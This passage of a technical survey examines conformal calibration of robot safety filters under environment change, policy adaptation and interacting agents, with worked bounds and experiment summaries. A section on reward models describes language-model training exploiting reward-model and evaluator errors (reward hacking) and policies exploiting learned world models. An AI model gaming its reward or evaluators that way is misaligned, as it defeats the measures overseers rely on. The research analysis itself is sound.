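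A hand-picked threshold can have as good a guarantee as a conformal one if engineers test it properly on held-out hazards and report an upper limit on its miss rate. Vovk observes that his guarantee for a particular calibration set closely resembles this kind of hold-out estimate. The advantage over untested hand-tuning therefore comes from measuring errors on held-out data, and conformal prediction is a convenient way to turn those measurements into a threshold.

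The defenders' argument is most convincing for harms that people can count after deployment, such as spills and collisions. It is weaker for quantities inside the model. Engineers could check the coverage of a ball in latent space thousands of times without learning how often the arm knocks over the vase. In that case, a precise percentage may mislead an operator more than an arbitrary threshold would, because the percentage looks like a failure rate.

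### Certifying the whole system

A guarantee for the whole system requires counting physical failures over complete runs, as in the second stage of Tabbara and colleagues' method. For a latent safety filter, engineers would have to freeze the whole system, including the encoder, and test it on starting states and environments drawn from the same distribution as in real use.

Even then, the result is an average over starting states, so a 1% failure rate could mean that the car always crashes in one rare traffic configuration. The impossibility results apply here too.

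*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* attempts a similar guarantee for a robot that updates its beliefs about people as it observes them. In its simulation, a car approaches someone crossing the road who may be on foot or on a Segway. The filter tracks the probability of each and stops guarding against one when its probability falls below 20%. This lets it be less cautious than a filter that always guards against both. But wrongly ruling out the Segway is dangerous, because a rider can move at 8 metres per second and a pedestrian at only 2. The simulated opponent learned to move in ways that kept the car uncertain.

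Lin and Bansal's test of a value function's level set could certify such a filter, but would not distinguish failures caused by wrong beliefs from those caused by a wrong value function. Raising the threshold until both are rare enough shrinks the certified set everywhere, even where the beliefs are reliable. The paper instead certifies and uses the filter only in a region where the beliefs are expected to be reliable. In simulation, this produced a significantly larger certified set than the standard test. The guarantee covers physical failure and includes the belief updates, which is more than most component guarantees offer. It still depends on simulated people behaving like real ones and on the car starting in the trusted region.

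Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, note that a filter's certificate is valid only in its operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which the filter's assumptions hold. They propose adjusting the filter's caution to the task policy's confidence. Every level of caution is safe inside the domain, so the filter can give a confident policy more freedom there. Low confidence makes the filter more cautious, which adds a margin outside the domain. In preliminary simulations of a small racing car, this method combined the strengths of permissive and cautious filters. The extra margin carries no guarantee, and it helps only if the task policy loses confidence where the filter's model fails.

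## Does calibration survive a change of environment?

Changes that the robot doesn't cause can break exchangeability, such as a road getting wet, a camera lens getting dirty, or a robot tested among students starting work in a care home. The miss rate that engineers calibrated may then no longer hold. A theorem limits how far the miss rate can rise, but the limit depends on a quantity that engineers rarely know.

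### A bound on the lost coverage

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, apply the theorem to a warning system that learns from a person's judgement. The person watches simulated flights of a quadcopter and stops each one that becomes unsafe. The states at which the flights stop are the recorded failures, and they determine when the system gives a warning:

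1. For each of the N recorded failures, measure the distance to the nearest other recorded failure.
2. Sort these distances and take the k-th smallest as the radius r, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
3. In operation, give a warning whenever the current state lies within r of any recorded failure.

The same failures define the warning region and calibrate it, so engineers don't have to hold any back. If new failures come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, the system misses at most a fraction α of them on average. In a test with camera images, a person flagged 45 of 200 simulated flights towards a gate, and the average miss rate over 20 random splits stayed below every target.

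The system can also trigger a backup policy that steers back towards earlier safe flights when the planned path enters the warning region. In another simulation, 52% of flights hit pillars that the planner didn't know about. When Feldman and colleagues added the backup policy, 14% of 50 flights ended in a collision.

Now suppose the environment changes, so that new failures follow a different distribution. The total-variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to the same set of states. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The theorem states that

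miss rate ≤ α + N/(N + 1) · (2d − d²)

(The published version has its inequality sign reversed, but the proof supports the version given here.) With 100 recorded failures and d = 0.05, the last factor is 0.0975 and the added term is 0.0965, so a 5% miss rate could rise to 14.7%. Once d exceeds about 0.8, the bound is above 100% and no longer limits the miss rate.

The term 2d − d² comes from the rank argument, which requires that swapping the new failure with a recorded one makes no difference. After the environment changes, each swap puts both cases in places that belong to the other's distribution. Each case fits its new place with probability 1 − d, so both fit with probability (1 − d)². The swap therefore makes a difference with probability at most 1 − (1 − d)² = 2d − d².

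A shorter argument gives a tighter limit in this setting. The recorded failures fix the warning region before the new failure occurs, and by the definition of d, the probability of any fixed region can fall by at most d. The miss rate therefore rises by at most d, from 5% to no more than 10% in the example. The longer formula comes from a more general theorem that also covers recorded cases from many different distributions.

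The miss rate depends only on the distribution of failures. If the quadcopter starts further from the obstacles but still hits them in the same places and at the same speeds, d is 0 and the miss rate doesn't change. The number of accidents can still rise. If a change raises the share of flights that fail from 10% to 30%, a system that misses 5% of failures will let 1.5% of all flights fail without a warning, up from 0.5%.

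### Why the distance is hard to know

Feldman and colleagues tested the bound by changing how often the quadcopter started on each side of a room, which changed the pillars it tended to hit. They aimed for a 5% miss rate and used 25 recorded failures. If only the mix of failure types changes, d is at most half the sum of the absolute changes in their shares. When the share of collisions on the upper side rises from 25% to 100%, d can be up to 0.75, and the theorem's upper limit on the miss rate is then 95%. The measured miss rate stayed near 5%. But when the recordings contained no upper-side collisions, the miss rate rose significantly as such collisions became more common.

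Engineers can therefore learn little about a change from the distance d unless they also know where the new failures occur. A large d is harmless if the new failures are close to old ones, but a pillar in a new place can cause failures that the system misses completely.

Estimating d requires failures from the new environment, which engineers don't have before deployment. Suppose failures are normally distributed along one coordinate and the change of environment shifts their mean by an eighth of a standard deviation, which makes d about 0.05. Even engineers who knew the old distribution exactly would need about 500 new failures to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift with a standard test at the 5% level.

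More dimensions make the distance larger. UNISafe's latent states for the robot arm have 1,536 coordinates. If that many independent coordinates each moved by an eighth of a standard deviation, d would be 0.99, and the bound would be useless even though every coordinate would look almost unchanged.

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022), Barber, Candès and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring the distance between the scores instead of the raw data. A change that doesn't affect the scores then doesn't reduce coverage, even if the images look very different. Engineers still need scores from the new environment to estimate the distance, and without further assumptions they cannot tell in advance whether coverage will fall or rise. If prediction errors become less variable, for example, coverage will rise because the old margins will be wider than necessary.

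Their theorem, from which Feldman and colleagues derived theirs, also lets engineers trust some calibration cases more than others. Each case gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and the new case gets a weight of 1. The threshold is the weighted quantile of the scores, and

miss rate ≤ α + Σᵢ wᵢ · dᵢ / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ)

where dᵢ measures how much swapping case i with the new one changes the distribution of the whole list of scores. If the environment drifts over time, the most recent case can have weight ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on, with ρ just below 1.

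Suppose the last 50 of 500 independent calibration cases come from a changed environment, and the distance between old and new scores is 0.2. With equal weights, the miss rate could rise by up to 32 percentage points. With ρ = 0.97, the old cases make up 21% of the total weight, and the miss rate could rise by up to 8 points. If the environment hasn't changed, the weights don't reduce coverage.

Down-weighting older cases reduces the effective sample size. A 5% target gives a finite threshold only if the weights of the calibration cases add up to at least 19, which requires ρ above 0.95. A 1% target requires ρ above 0.99, so cases from the old environment lose influence more slowly.

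On Australian electricity data with a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. Likelihood-ratio weights can correct for a larger change, but only if engineers know how much more or less common each input has become. Barber and colleagues' weights require only a rough idea of which cases are still relevant. But unlike a power company, which records every error in its forecasts, a robot may have no recorded failures from the new environment.

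### Margins that vary by region

Ordinary movements are much easier to collect than failures. Marques and Berenson (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration*, let a robot record its movements in the new environment and use them to correct an old model. Their method, LUCCa, starts from a model that predicts the next state as a normal distribution. It then adjusts the size of that distribution separately in each region:

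1. Score each recorded movement by the distance between the predicted and actual next state, measured in predicted standard deviations (the Mahalanobis distance).
2. Fit a decision tree to some of the recordings. The tree divides the combinations of state and action into regions where the scores are similar.
3. In each region, use the remaining recordings to find the conformal threshold q.
4. Multiply the predicted covariance by q²/c, where c is the value that the squared score would stay below with probability 1 − α if the model were correct.

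For a state with four coordinates and a 10% miss rate, c is 7.8. If q = 4 on a slippery patch, the factor is 16/7.8, or about 2.1, so the region around the prediction becomes 1.4 times as wide in every direction. On dry ground, where the model is accurate, the factor stays near 1. A single margin for the whole environment would be too wide on dry ground or too narrow on the patch.

The guarantee holds within each region of the tree, for any true dynamics, even if they change abruptly at the edge of the patch. Each region needs at least nine recordings for a 10% miss rate. The main assumption is that the recordings come from the environment in which the robot will operate. LUCCa's guarantee therefore allows for a change of environment between training and calibration, but not between calibration and use. If rain later made the dry ground slippery, the tree would still apply the old factors,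 because they depend only on the state and the action.

Marques and Berenson tested LUCCa on a simulated robot that accelerates in two directions and can build up a lot of momentum. In the low-friction areas, its speed and acceleration had 1.3 times the effect that the model predicted. They simulated 2,500 outcomes for each of four manoeuvres, two of them in a low-friction area. LUCCa's predicted region for the first step contained the true state at least 90% of the time in all four. The uncorrected model's region contained it well under 90% of the time in the low-friction area, and the model did worse with each further step.

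LUCCa's coverage also stayed above 90% at later steps, although the proof for those steps does not apply to this robot. The proof requires at least as many controls as state coordinates, and the robot has two controls and four coordinates. The later regions were wider than necessary because LUCCa applies its factor again at every step. With a factor of 1.5, eight steps multiply the variance of the initial uncertainty by about 26. Marques and Berenson planned only eight steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds, because over a much longer horizon the regions would have grown so wide that no path looked safe.

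They then ran the planner 30 times on each of four courses. The table shows three of the courses, and on the fourth LUCCa reached the goal every time.

| Course | Collisions, uncorrected model | Collisions, LUCCa | Steps to goal, uncorrected model | Steps to goal, LUCCa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 30% | 0% | 410 | 386 |
| L-turn | 80% | 3% | 292 | 363 |
| Passage | 83% | 0% | 367 | 505 |

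LUCCa took 24% more steps than the uncorrected model on the L-turn and 38% more in the passage. These figures include only successful runs, and the uncorrected model had only six on the L-turn and five in the passage, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The fall in collisions is too large to be due to chance. But Marques and Berenson compared LUCCa only with an uncorrected model, so the experiment shows that calibrating in the new environment helps without testing whether giving each region its own margin adds to the benefit.

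### Weighted margins inside a planner

A robot may also have to cross an area where it has no recordings. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, object that LUCCa cannot extrapolate there, because it relies on exchangeable data. Their planner uses Barber and colleagues' weights, but bases them on distance instead of time. For a planned state and action, a calibration case has the weight

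wᵢ = ρ^(distance between the planned pair and case i)

This assumes the model's errors change smoothly, so recordings from nearby states are the best guide. A second neural network predicts the likely size and direction of the error at each planned step. The weighted quantile then scales this prediction into an ellipsoid that should contain the true error.

The planner passes these ellipsoids to system level synthesis, a method from control theory that chooses a path together with the corrections the robot will make if it strays. The method computes a tube containing every state that errors within the ellipsoids could lead to, and keeps the tube clear of obstacles. Planning the corrections in advance makes the tube much narrower. If each step can add an error of 0.1 metres, the robot could be 1 metre off course after ten steps without corrections, but never more than 0.2 metres off if each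 correction halves the existing deviation. The planner can also choose a route through areas where the predicted errors are smaller.

The weights limit how far from the data the robot can go. Suppose ρ = 0.5, each step has an error budget of 0.5%, and all 1,000 calibration cases are equally far from the planned state. The weights must then add up to at least 199, which is possible only if the cases are within a distance of 2.3. Beyond that distance, the margin is infinite. A larger ρ extends the range by giving more weight to distant cases, which may be less relevant.

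Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the error stays inside its ellipsoid at every step of a plan, except with a probability of at most

Σₖ (αₖ + 2 · weighted total-variation distance + tube term)

where the sum runs over the steps of the plan, αₖ is the error budget of step k, and the tube term allows for the robot not being exactly on the planned path. In a ten-step plan with a budget of 0.5% per step, the budgets add up to 5%. A weighted distance of only 0.01 at each step would add another 20%, even without the tube term. The planner doesn't know this distance, so it can't tell the operator the resulting probability.

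The proof also assumes that the calibration data are independent of the states the robot visits. This assumption is hard to satisfy because the planner chooses its route using margins computed from those data.

In simulations of a car with four state coordinates and a quadcopter with twelve, the method was safer than planners with a fixed error bound or no error bound, especially outside the training data. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that a robot may perform its task less well outside that data, as long as it stays safe. They study moves into unfamiliar states under the same physics. If the road gets wet, the method still gives full weight to dry-road recordings from the same place, and the margin adjusts only after new recordings outnumber them.

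### A monitor with a worst-case fallback

A robot can stop relying on its predictions after a change instead of trying to keep them calibrated. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2025) takes this approach in SODA-MPC, a controller for a car among pedestrians. An ensemble of neural networks predicts where a pedestrian will walk. As long as the networks agree, the car plans around their average prediction. If their disagreement exceeds a threshold, the car avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed.

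Disagreement is measured as the largest singular value of the predictions' covariance matrix, which shows how far the predictions spread in the direction where they differ most. As in UNISafe, conformal prediction sets the threshold to limit false alarms in familiar conditions. This guarantee doesn't have to survive a change of environment, because it is meant to keep the car from switching to the fallback too often when the environment hasn't changed.

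After the environment changes, safety depends on two conditions that calibration doesn't test. The networks' predictions have to disagree, which didn't happen with UNISafe on the slippery patch, and the pedestrian has to stay below the assumed maximum speed.

Contreras and colleagues trained and calibrated the ensemble on recordings of real pedestrians, then tested the car in simulated crossings. The monitor reached its target accuracy, within the range that theory predicts. SODA-MPC was safer and completed its task more often than two other conformal planners that did not adapt to unfamiliar situations. The method also worked with Trajectron++, a larger predictor of traffic movements that was trained and calibrated on data from real streets.

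The fallback can still severely restrict where the car can drive whenever it is active. If the assumed maximum speed is 2 metres per second, a pedestrian can reach any point within 6 metres in three seconds, and the car has to keep out of that circle. To allow for someone on a Segway at 8 metres per second, the radius would have to be 24 metres, which would block most city streets.

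## Does calibration survive a policy that adapts to the filter?

A robot's own behavior can invalidate its calibration, even if road conditions don't change. When the filter overrides the task policy, the robot reaches states that may be missing from the calibration data. When a policy searches for the best action that the filter accepts, it tends to find actions whose danger the filter underestimates. The people and other robots nearby also respond to changes in the robot's behavior, so their behavior may no longer match the calibration data.

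### The same physics with different actions

In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured how much coverage a world model can lose when only the choice of actions changes. They used 192 recorded transitions from a real robot arm and a fixed model that predicts the latent state of the next camera image. To imitate a change of policy, they drew mostly small movements for calibration and mostly large ones for the test. The model's errors were greater for large movements, so coverage fell well below the 90% target.

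| Distance between old and new distributions | Coverage, ordinary calibration | Coverage, reweighted calibration | Effective number of calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

The weight of each calibration case is the product of two ratios: how much more often the robot now visits that state, and how much more often it now chooses that action there. A safety filter changes both, because replacing an action also changes where the robot goes next. Mittal and Gupta estimated the combined ratio by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which requires no recorded outcomes. The weights restored coverage, but under the largest change 500 weighted cases were only as informative as 73 equally weighted ones.

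The test was easier than real use, because calibration and test cases came from the same 192 transitions. A backup policy may take actions that are rare in the old data. Suppose one of 500 recordings shows hard braking, and the filtered car brakes hard 20% of the time. That recording gets a weight of 100. A new case of hard braking gets the same weight, which is a sixth of the total. Because a sixth is more than 10%, the new case's 90% margin is infinite. If no recording shows hard braking, reweighting cannot correct for its absence. Cao and Bansal concede this gap for recovery actions.

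One intervention can also lead to the next. When UNISafe stalled in Cao and Bansal's arm simulation, its interventions had often driven the arm into unfamiliar states. Cao and Bansal add that their task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention, so even a well-timed one could leave the task unfinished.

### Searching for the filter's mistakes

Suppose a filter's errors are independent and Gaussian, and its margin is 1.64 standard deviations. For one randomly chosen action, the filter underestimates the danger by more than the margin 5% of the time. Among 100 candidate actions, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If all the candidates are equally dangerous, a planner that picks the one with the lowest predicted danger picks the one whose danger the filter underestimates most, by 2.5 standard deviations on average.

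The bias is smaller if the candidates differ in actual danger, because the planner then selects partly for actual safety. If actual danger is Gaussian with the same spread as the errors, the chosen action's error averages 1.8 standard deviations, and if the spread is three times as large, it averages 0.8.

Errors for similar actions also tend to resemble each other. The table shows the effect for 100 equally dangerous candidates.

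| Correlation between the candidates' errors | Chance that at least one exceeds the margin | Average of the largest error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 5% | 0 |

Correlation between the candidates' errors helps because a planner gains nothing by choosing between candidates with the same error. But if the correlation is 1 and the margin fails, it fails for all 100 candidates at once.

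A margin that covers all the candidates avoids the problem. By the union bound, a total error probability of at most 5% across 100 candidates allows 0.05% for each. That requires a margin of 3.3 standard deviations and, with split conformal prediction, at least 1,999 calibration cases.

How much selection occurs depends on how the policy uses the filter. A task policy trained without the filter does not search for the filter's mistakes, but a planner that submits a new action after each rejection does. If the filter misses 5% of dangerous actions independently, a planner that keeps proposing dangerous actions will more likely than not get one accepted within 14 attempts. A policy that continues training with the filter in place can learn which dangerous actions the filter accepts.

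The same bias affects the choice between whole policies. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformal Policy Control* that the most aggressive candidate that still looks safe tends to be one whose risk was underestimated. The chosen policy then changes the inputs, and this change is called feedback covariate shift because engineers used earlier data to choose the policy.

Engineers can avoid this bias by choosing the action first and calibrating afterwards. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) uses only calibration cases in which the old policy took the action that the new rule recommends, and weights each one by the inverse of the old policy's probability of taking that action. The calibration errors then include the effect of selection. However, if the old policy chose evenly among 100 actions, only about 1% of the cases qualify.

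### Policies that exploit learned models

*RENEW* (2026) describes model exploitation as what happens when a policy finds transitions that a learned model predicts wrongly and uses them to achieve high returns that do not carry over to the real system. A latent safety filter is vulnerable to this because its backup policy learns inside the world model. The false jump out of the purple rectangle is an example.

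Researchers have studied the problem extensively in offline reinforcement learning. As *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) recounts, MOReL (2020) discouraged policies from entering uncertain regions, and MOPO (2020) subtracted an uncertainty penalty from the reward. MOReL treated highly uncertain transitions as leading to a state the policy could never leave, much as UNISafe later treated them as failures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as the model rating one policy above another when the opposite is true. By this definition, a model can have large errors without being exploitable, provided it ranks the policies correctly.

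Optimising against a model does not always produce a large gap between predicted and actual returns. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences when swinging up a simulated two-link pendulum, and suggested that short predictions and replanning at every step explain this. The test used three training seeds with ten episodes each and measured average returns, which a model can predict accurately even if it misses a rare failure. A safety value function also has to cover a longer horizon than a short plan does.

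### Evidence from reward models

Language-model training is a closely related case. A reward model is a network that predicts how people would rate a response, and training adjusts the language model to raise the predicted rating. Reward hacking occurs when the predicted rating keeps rising but the quality of the responses does not.

Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and used either the lowest score or a score that accounted for the variance among the models, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). Such ensembles often reduced reward hacking, but Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that optimisation could still exploit errors shared by every member. Ensembles worked better when their members differed before reward-model training.

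Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse these shared errors. If J models each have error variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the error from σ to 0.45σ if the models' errors are independent, but only to 0.92σ if the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 equally good candidates then inflates the score by an average of 2.3σ with the correlated models, compared with 1.1σ with independent ones. The inflation is smaller if errors are also correlated across candidates.

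Afrin and Shihab show that selecting from K candidates causes an average inflation of at most √(2v · ln K), where v limits the spread of the average error. Raising K from 100 to 10,000 increases this bound only from 3.0 to 4.3 standard deviations. The bound also holds for a search that learns from earlier scores, but only if the errors remain calibrated given everything the search has learned. They also prove that engineers cannot detect a shared error from the models' scores alone. A high score from every model could mean a good response or a shared mistake, so engineers need an outside measurement to tell which.

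*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking, using a bound that depends on how close the average is to the true reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), however, training against several evaluators only made the reward curve smoother. Accuracy on school math problems rose and then fell, while the evaluators' combined score kept rising. The two results are compatible because averaging does not remove a bias that all the evaluators share.

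*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model has to be reliable on the inputs that optimisation will reach, not just on those already labelled. The same is true of a safety filter, but it usually faces weaker optimisation pressure. Training pushes a reward model's score as high as possible, whereas a task policy gains nothing from raising a safety value further above the threshold. A robot may also have fewer actions to choose from. The Dubins car has three, and the largest of three independent errors averages 0.85 standard deviations. Over ten steps, though, the car has 59,049 possible action sequences.

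The reward-model results are therefore good evidence that adding networks will not remove a shared error, but they provide little evidence about how often a robot would find one.

### When other agents respond

A car that keeps far away from pedestrians records how they walk when no car is near. If engineers use those recordings to justify a smaller margin, the car drives closer and pedestrians step aside, so the recordings no longer apply. The margin determines the car's plan, the plan changes how pedestrians behave, and their behaviour determines the margin needed.

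Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this circularity by limiting how much each update can change the pedestrian's path:

1. Start with a margin r that is wide enough for the first plan to be safe.
2. Run the plan many times and record the pedestrian's path.
3. Score each run by the largest distance between predicted and actual position, and compute the conformal threshold q.
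4. Add the furthest that the next change of plan could move the pedestrian. The sum is the new margin r′.
5. Compute the plan for r′ and repeat.

The fourth step relies on a bound. For the same random influences on the pedestrian,

largest change in the pedestrian's position ≤ β · largest change in the car's control inputs

The constant β combines how strongly the inputs move the car, how strongly the car affects the pedestrian, and how quickly small differences in the pedestrian's path grow.

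The new plan depends on r′, and r′ depends on how much the plan changes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues can search for the smallest margin that satisfies both conditions, or use a formula. For the formula, they assume that changing the margin by one metre changes the control inputs by at most L. With κ = β · L, it is enough that

r′ = q + κ · |r′ − r|

which gives

- r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q is at most r,
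- r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q is greater than r.

Suppose r = 2 metres, q = 1 metre and κ = 0.25. The new margin is 1.2 metres, because reducing the margin by 0.8 metres can move the pedestrian by at most 0.2 metres, which is added to q. If κ were 1 or more, the second formula would fail, because each widening of the margin could move the pedestrian by at least as much as the margin widened.

Under the theorem, for each update, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration runs, a new run is safe with probability at least 1 − α, provided the planner finds a plan that respects the new margin. Convergence requires κ below 1/3. The proof bounds the distance from the final margin after each update by 2κ/(1 − κ) times the previous distance, plus sampling error. This factor is 0.67 when κ = 0.25 and 3 when κ = 0.6.

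In the first experiment, a simulated pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, but the predictor did not account for this reaction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used 1,000 runs per update, α = 10% and δ = 5%. The table shows how often the pedestrian's whole path stayed within the margin.

| Method | Recalibrates after each update | Allows for the next change of plan | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
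| Full method | Yes | Yes | At least the 90% target |
| Recalibration only | Yes | No | Near zero at first, then recovers |
| One calibration, with the car present | No | Yes | Falls to near zero |
| One calibration, without interaction | No | No | Falls to near zero |

The full method reduced the margin to about 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the two methods that calibrated once. Those two had lower planning costs, but their margins no longer covered the pedestrian's reaction. A pedestrian who steps away from the car can leave the predicted region and be safer, so low coverage does not necessarily mean collisions here.

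In the second experiment, one quadcopter flew among five others, with 200 runs per update. The margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre, and the reward for progress towards the goal rose from 1.6 to 2.7. There were no collisions with any of the methods. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest that the other quadcopters had already learned to fly among collision-avoiding agents, so they reacted little to each update. The experiment therefore shows that the method can reduce unnecessary caution, but not that it prevents collisions.

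The quadcopter test used κ = 0.6, which is outside the convergence condition. The margin may have settled anyway because the proof assumes the worst case, in which the margin has to grow. When it shrinks, the factor is only 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75.

The main difficulty is finding β. Over a long run, a calculated β can become far too large to be useful. If a difference in the pedestrian's position can grow by 5% per step, it can grow more than elevenfold in 50 steps. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating β by comparing the paths observed at several margins. On a real road, that would mean testing narrow margins before the guarantee covers them. The theorem also assumes that the pedestrian keeps reacting in the same way, which would not hold if people learned that the car always yields.

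*Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (Prashar, 2024) instead looks for agents that behave unusually during operation and widens the margin for them. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the idea of a margin for the next update to several robots whose policies change together.

### What each source of caution guarantees

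| Source of caution | What holds when the policy adapts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | The bound covers every action at once, including those a search selects | The assumed norm is too low, or other agents' reactions change the function |
| Model disagreement | No guarantee | A search finds errors that the networks share |
| Held-out calibration | No guarantee for a new policy without reweighting, a margin for the change, or new data | The new policy takes actions missing from the data |
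| Online correction | The long-run share of errors stays near the target | The errors occur at the most dangerous moments |

Online correction has the broadest guarantee, but it limits only the filter's average error rate, and a policy that benefits from the filter's errors may cause them in the most dangerous situations.

### Recalibrating after every update

If engineers freeze the new policy and recalibrate on fresh runs, the calibration for that policy accounts for the filter's interventions, the errors that the policy selects and the other agents' reactions. But applying the new margin changes the policy again, which is why recalibration alone failed in the car test until the margin stopped changing.

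Each update also requires data from a policy that engineers have not yet tested. With 1,000 runs per update and α = 10%, the guarantee of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues permits about 100 unsafe runs per update, or 2,000 over 20 updates. Their experiments don't show that a robot would have that many, but engineers who want fewer have to choose a lower α, which takes more data. With δ = 5%, their formula requires at least 150 runs for α = 10%, 600 for 5% and about 15,000 for 1%.

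Repeated calibration also raises the chance that at least one margin will be too small. If that chance is 5% for each calibration, it can be as high as 64% across 20. Lowering δ to 0.25% per calibration keeps the total chance at or below 5%, but raises the minimum for α = 10% from 150 to 300 runs per update.

A filter calibrated on failures needs at least 19 of them for a 5% miss rate, or 190 over ten policy updates if engineers collect a new set each time. Collecting 19 failures takes about 1,900 runs if the policy fails in 1% of them, and about 19,000 if an improved policy fails in 0.1%. Staging failures reduces the number of runs, and using a simulator avoids physical damage, but both have to reproduce the failures that the new policy would cause. Engineers can reweight old failures instead of collecting new ones only if the old policy sometimes failed in the same way.

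Engineers can also update less often, which reduces how many times they must collect new data and recalibrate. But each update is then larger, and the margin for the change of plan grows with the size of the update.
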